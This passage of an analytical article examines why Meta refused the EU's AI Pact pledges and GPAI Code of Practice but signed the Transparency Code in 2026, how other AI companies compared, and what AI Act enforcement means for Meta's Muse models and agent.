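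Meta could also have signed part of the code. According to MLex, the Commission had already said that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Two weeks after Meta's refusal, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Since Meta refused all three chapters, it probably either objected to the code as a whole or did not want to be seen endorsing it.

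### What Meta must do instead

The Commission rejects Kaplan's second objection. It says in its questions and answers that the code creates no new obligations and helps providers comply with the Act "without exceeding its scope". This is formally right, because no company has to sign.

In practice, though, the code also matters to companies that reject it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report their own measures to the AI Office and are expected to explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares a company's measures with those in the code. The AI Office will therefore probably judge Meta partly against a text it turned down. This gives Kaplan's complaint some force if the code really does go further than the Act, but it also means Meta gained less freedom by refusing than it might appear.

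Companies that have not signed the code may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and it promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they could not implement everything immediately. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

Refusing to sign the Code had little immediate effect on Meta. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, and models already on the market before 2 August 2025, including the Llama models Meta was offering in Europe when Kaplan wrote his post, have until August 2027 to comply. The main thing Meta gave up was legal certainty for later models.

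### The code that Meta signed

In July 2026 Meta joined the code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content, or Transparency Code. The code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated material and label deepfakes. Initial signatories had to submit their forms by 27 July, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Article 50's duties began to apply on 2 August.

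Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, explained the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. He argued that people increasingly need tools to identify AI-generated media as it becomes more photorealistic. He wrote that Meta had been working on labels since February 2024 and was developing technical solutions with other companies. He also said that Meta had confirmed its decision "earlier this week". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates his post to Tuesday 28 July, so Meta probably confirmed the decision on the day of the deadline.

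Reinisch also warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and add "regulatory complexity for providers". Google had signed four days earlier with a similar warning. Meta complained about European regulation in the same blog post that announced it was signing a European code, which suggests that its complaints are a poor guide to what it will sign.

The code has one section for providers, on machine-readable marking, and another for deployers, on visible labels. On the European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, Meta appears only in the section for providers, as do Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

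According to PPC Land, that section requires providers to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). A company of Meta's size must offer a free tool for detecting its marks, and by 2 February 2027 signatories must have a way to make their detection systems work together.

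The code overlaps considerably with the AI Pact's optional commitments on marking content. Meta declined those commitments in 2024 and accepted a much stricter version less than two years later. It also had to accept the whole section, whereas the Pact would have let it choose individual commitments.

Marking content is therefore unlikely to have put Meta off the Pact, especially since the company had begun its own labelling work seven months before the signing event. Meta's legal position changed more than its view of labels did. By July 2026 the duty and its fines were days away, and signing gave Meta a recognised way to show compliance.

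### The three decisions compared

| | AI Pact pledges | GPAI Code | Transparency Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance, high-risk systems and AI literacy, with optional commitments on matters such as marking content | Documentation, copyright and systemic risks of general-purpose models | Marking and labelling of AI-generated content |
| Legal effect of signing | None | Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the duties for models | Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the marking and labelling duties |
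| Meta's stated reason | It was focusing on complying with the AI Act | Legal uncertainties and measures beyond the Act | People need help to identify AI-generated media |
| Did Meta leave the door open? | Yes, it might join "at a later stage" | Kaplan mentioned no possibility of signing later | Not applicable, since Meta signed |
| Outcome | Meta has not signed | Meta has not signed | Meta signed the section for providers in July 2026 |

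The first decision was arguably an early sign of the second. In 2024 Meta's spokesperson warned that Europe could miss a great opportunity, and in 2025 Kaplan warned that it would throttle AI. Both times Meta preferred to answer to the law alone while Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Skipping the pledges also showed that Meta was willing to stand apart from those companies and accept the press coverage. By the end of 2024, an observer could reasonably have thought Meta somewhat more likely than Google to refuse the EU's next voluntary document.

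However, Meta's stated reason for not signing the pledges, taken at face value, suggested that it would sign the GPAI Code. The company said in 2024 that it was busy complying with the AI Act. The Code was a tool for complying with the Act, and the Commission promised that signing would reduce the administrative burden.

All three decisions fit the theory that Meta signs when it gets a legal benefit and can accept the content. The pledges offered no legal benefit, and Meta objected to the content of the GPAI Code. A broader theory, that Meta's explanation was a polite excuse and the company simply dislikes voluntary commitments to the EU, would account for both refusals but not for its signing of the Transparency Code. The narrower theory is easy to construct after the fact, though, and three decisions are too few to test it.

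Timing also counts against a strong link. The experts had not begun drafting the GPAI Code when Meta's spokesperson commented on the Pact, and the pledges left out general-purpose models, so Meta could not have been rejecting the Code's measures. By February 2025, Kaplan had said publicly in Brussels that the draft code was unworkable, which was much better evidence of what Meta would do than the spokesperson's email.

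### Did the Pact predict what other companies did?

If staying out of the Pact predicted refusal of the Code of Practice, it should have done so for other companies too. The table combines the 2024 signatories with the lists in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and on its page for the Transparency Code.

| Company | AI Pact pledges in 2024 | GPAI Code | Transparency Code |
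|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Musk's social network X declined | Signed one chapter of three | Not listed |
| Meta | Did not sign | Refused | Signed |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the Pact pledges and the GPAI Code, as the theory would predict. But Anthropic and Mistral stayed out of the Pact and then signed all three chapters of the Code. Mistral is the most telling comparison with Meta because it also releases open models, which Kaplan had complained the Code would hinder.

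xAI is harder to classify. It was X that declined the Pact, and the two were separate companies in 2024. xAI's partial signature could count as half a success for the theory, but it accepted the chapter on the most serious risks, which is hardly a general rejection of European oversight.

Meta's refusal can't count as evidence for the theory that a company's decision on the Pact predicted its decision on the GPAI Code, because the theory was meant to explain that refusal. Excluding Meta and xAI, all six remaining companies signed the Code, whatever they had done about the Pact. The sample is tiny, and when nearly every company signs, no earlier decision can predict much. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

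The theory remains weak when more companies are included. Apple and Nvidia signed neither the Pact nor the GPAI Code, but Samsung and Salesforce signed the Pact and did not sign the Code either. Some of these companies may have had no model to which the Code was relevant, so their absence is much weaker evidence than Kaplan's public refusal.

Companies' decisions on the Pact were thus generally a poor predictor of their decisions on the GPAI Code. Meta's refusal to sign in 2024 was a reason to think it slightly more likely to refuse the Code, but not enough to predict that confidently.

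### Meta under the AI Act since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

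As of early December 2026, no formal request to Meta or case against it under the AI Act had become public. WSGR notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail, so an undisclosed dialogue with Meta could be under way.

The Commission has meanwhile pursued Meta under other rules, in two cases that do not concern the GPAI Code. In June it ordered the company to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots during an investigation, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). In July it preliminarily found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram breached the Digital Services Act.

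Meta's models have changed since Kaplan complained about the burden on open ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and considers it a match for ChatGPT and Claude in coding and professional work. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary while publishing the parameters of Muse Spark Open.

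Releasing the model openly would in any case bring Meta only limited relief, because the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta believes, it very likely counts as a model with systemic risk. Meta would then have to meet its full set of duties to the AI Office, without the code as a ready-made way to show compliance.

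The issue became more pressing when Meta brought its personal agent, also called Muse, to Europe. The agent carries out tasks across a user's connected accounts, such as booking a trip, and Muse Wonder was to power its paid version. On 30 November the Cyprus News Agency reported that the Commission had confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming release. Meta announced the launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026), about three months after the agent's first users got access. According to GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), adults could use the agent on phones and the web.

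According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office directly supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and the model inside it. Meta can therefore point to the Transparency Code when the AI Office asks how it marks content generated by Muse, but if asked about the underlying model's documentation, copyright policy or systemic risks, it will have to show compliance without the Code of Practice, which it refused to sign.
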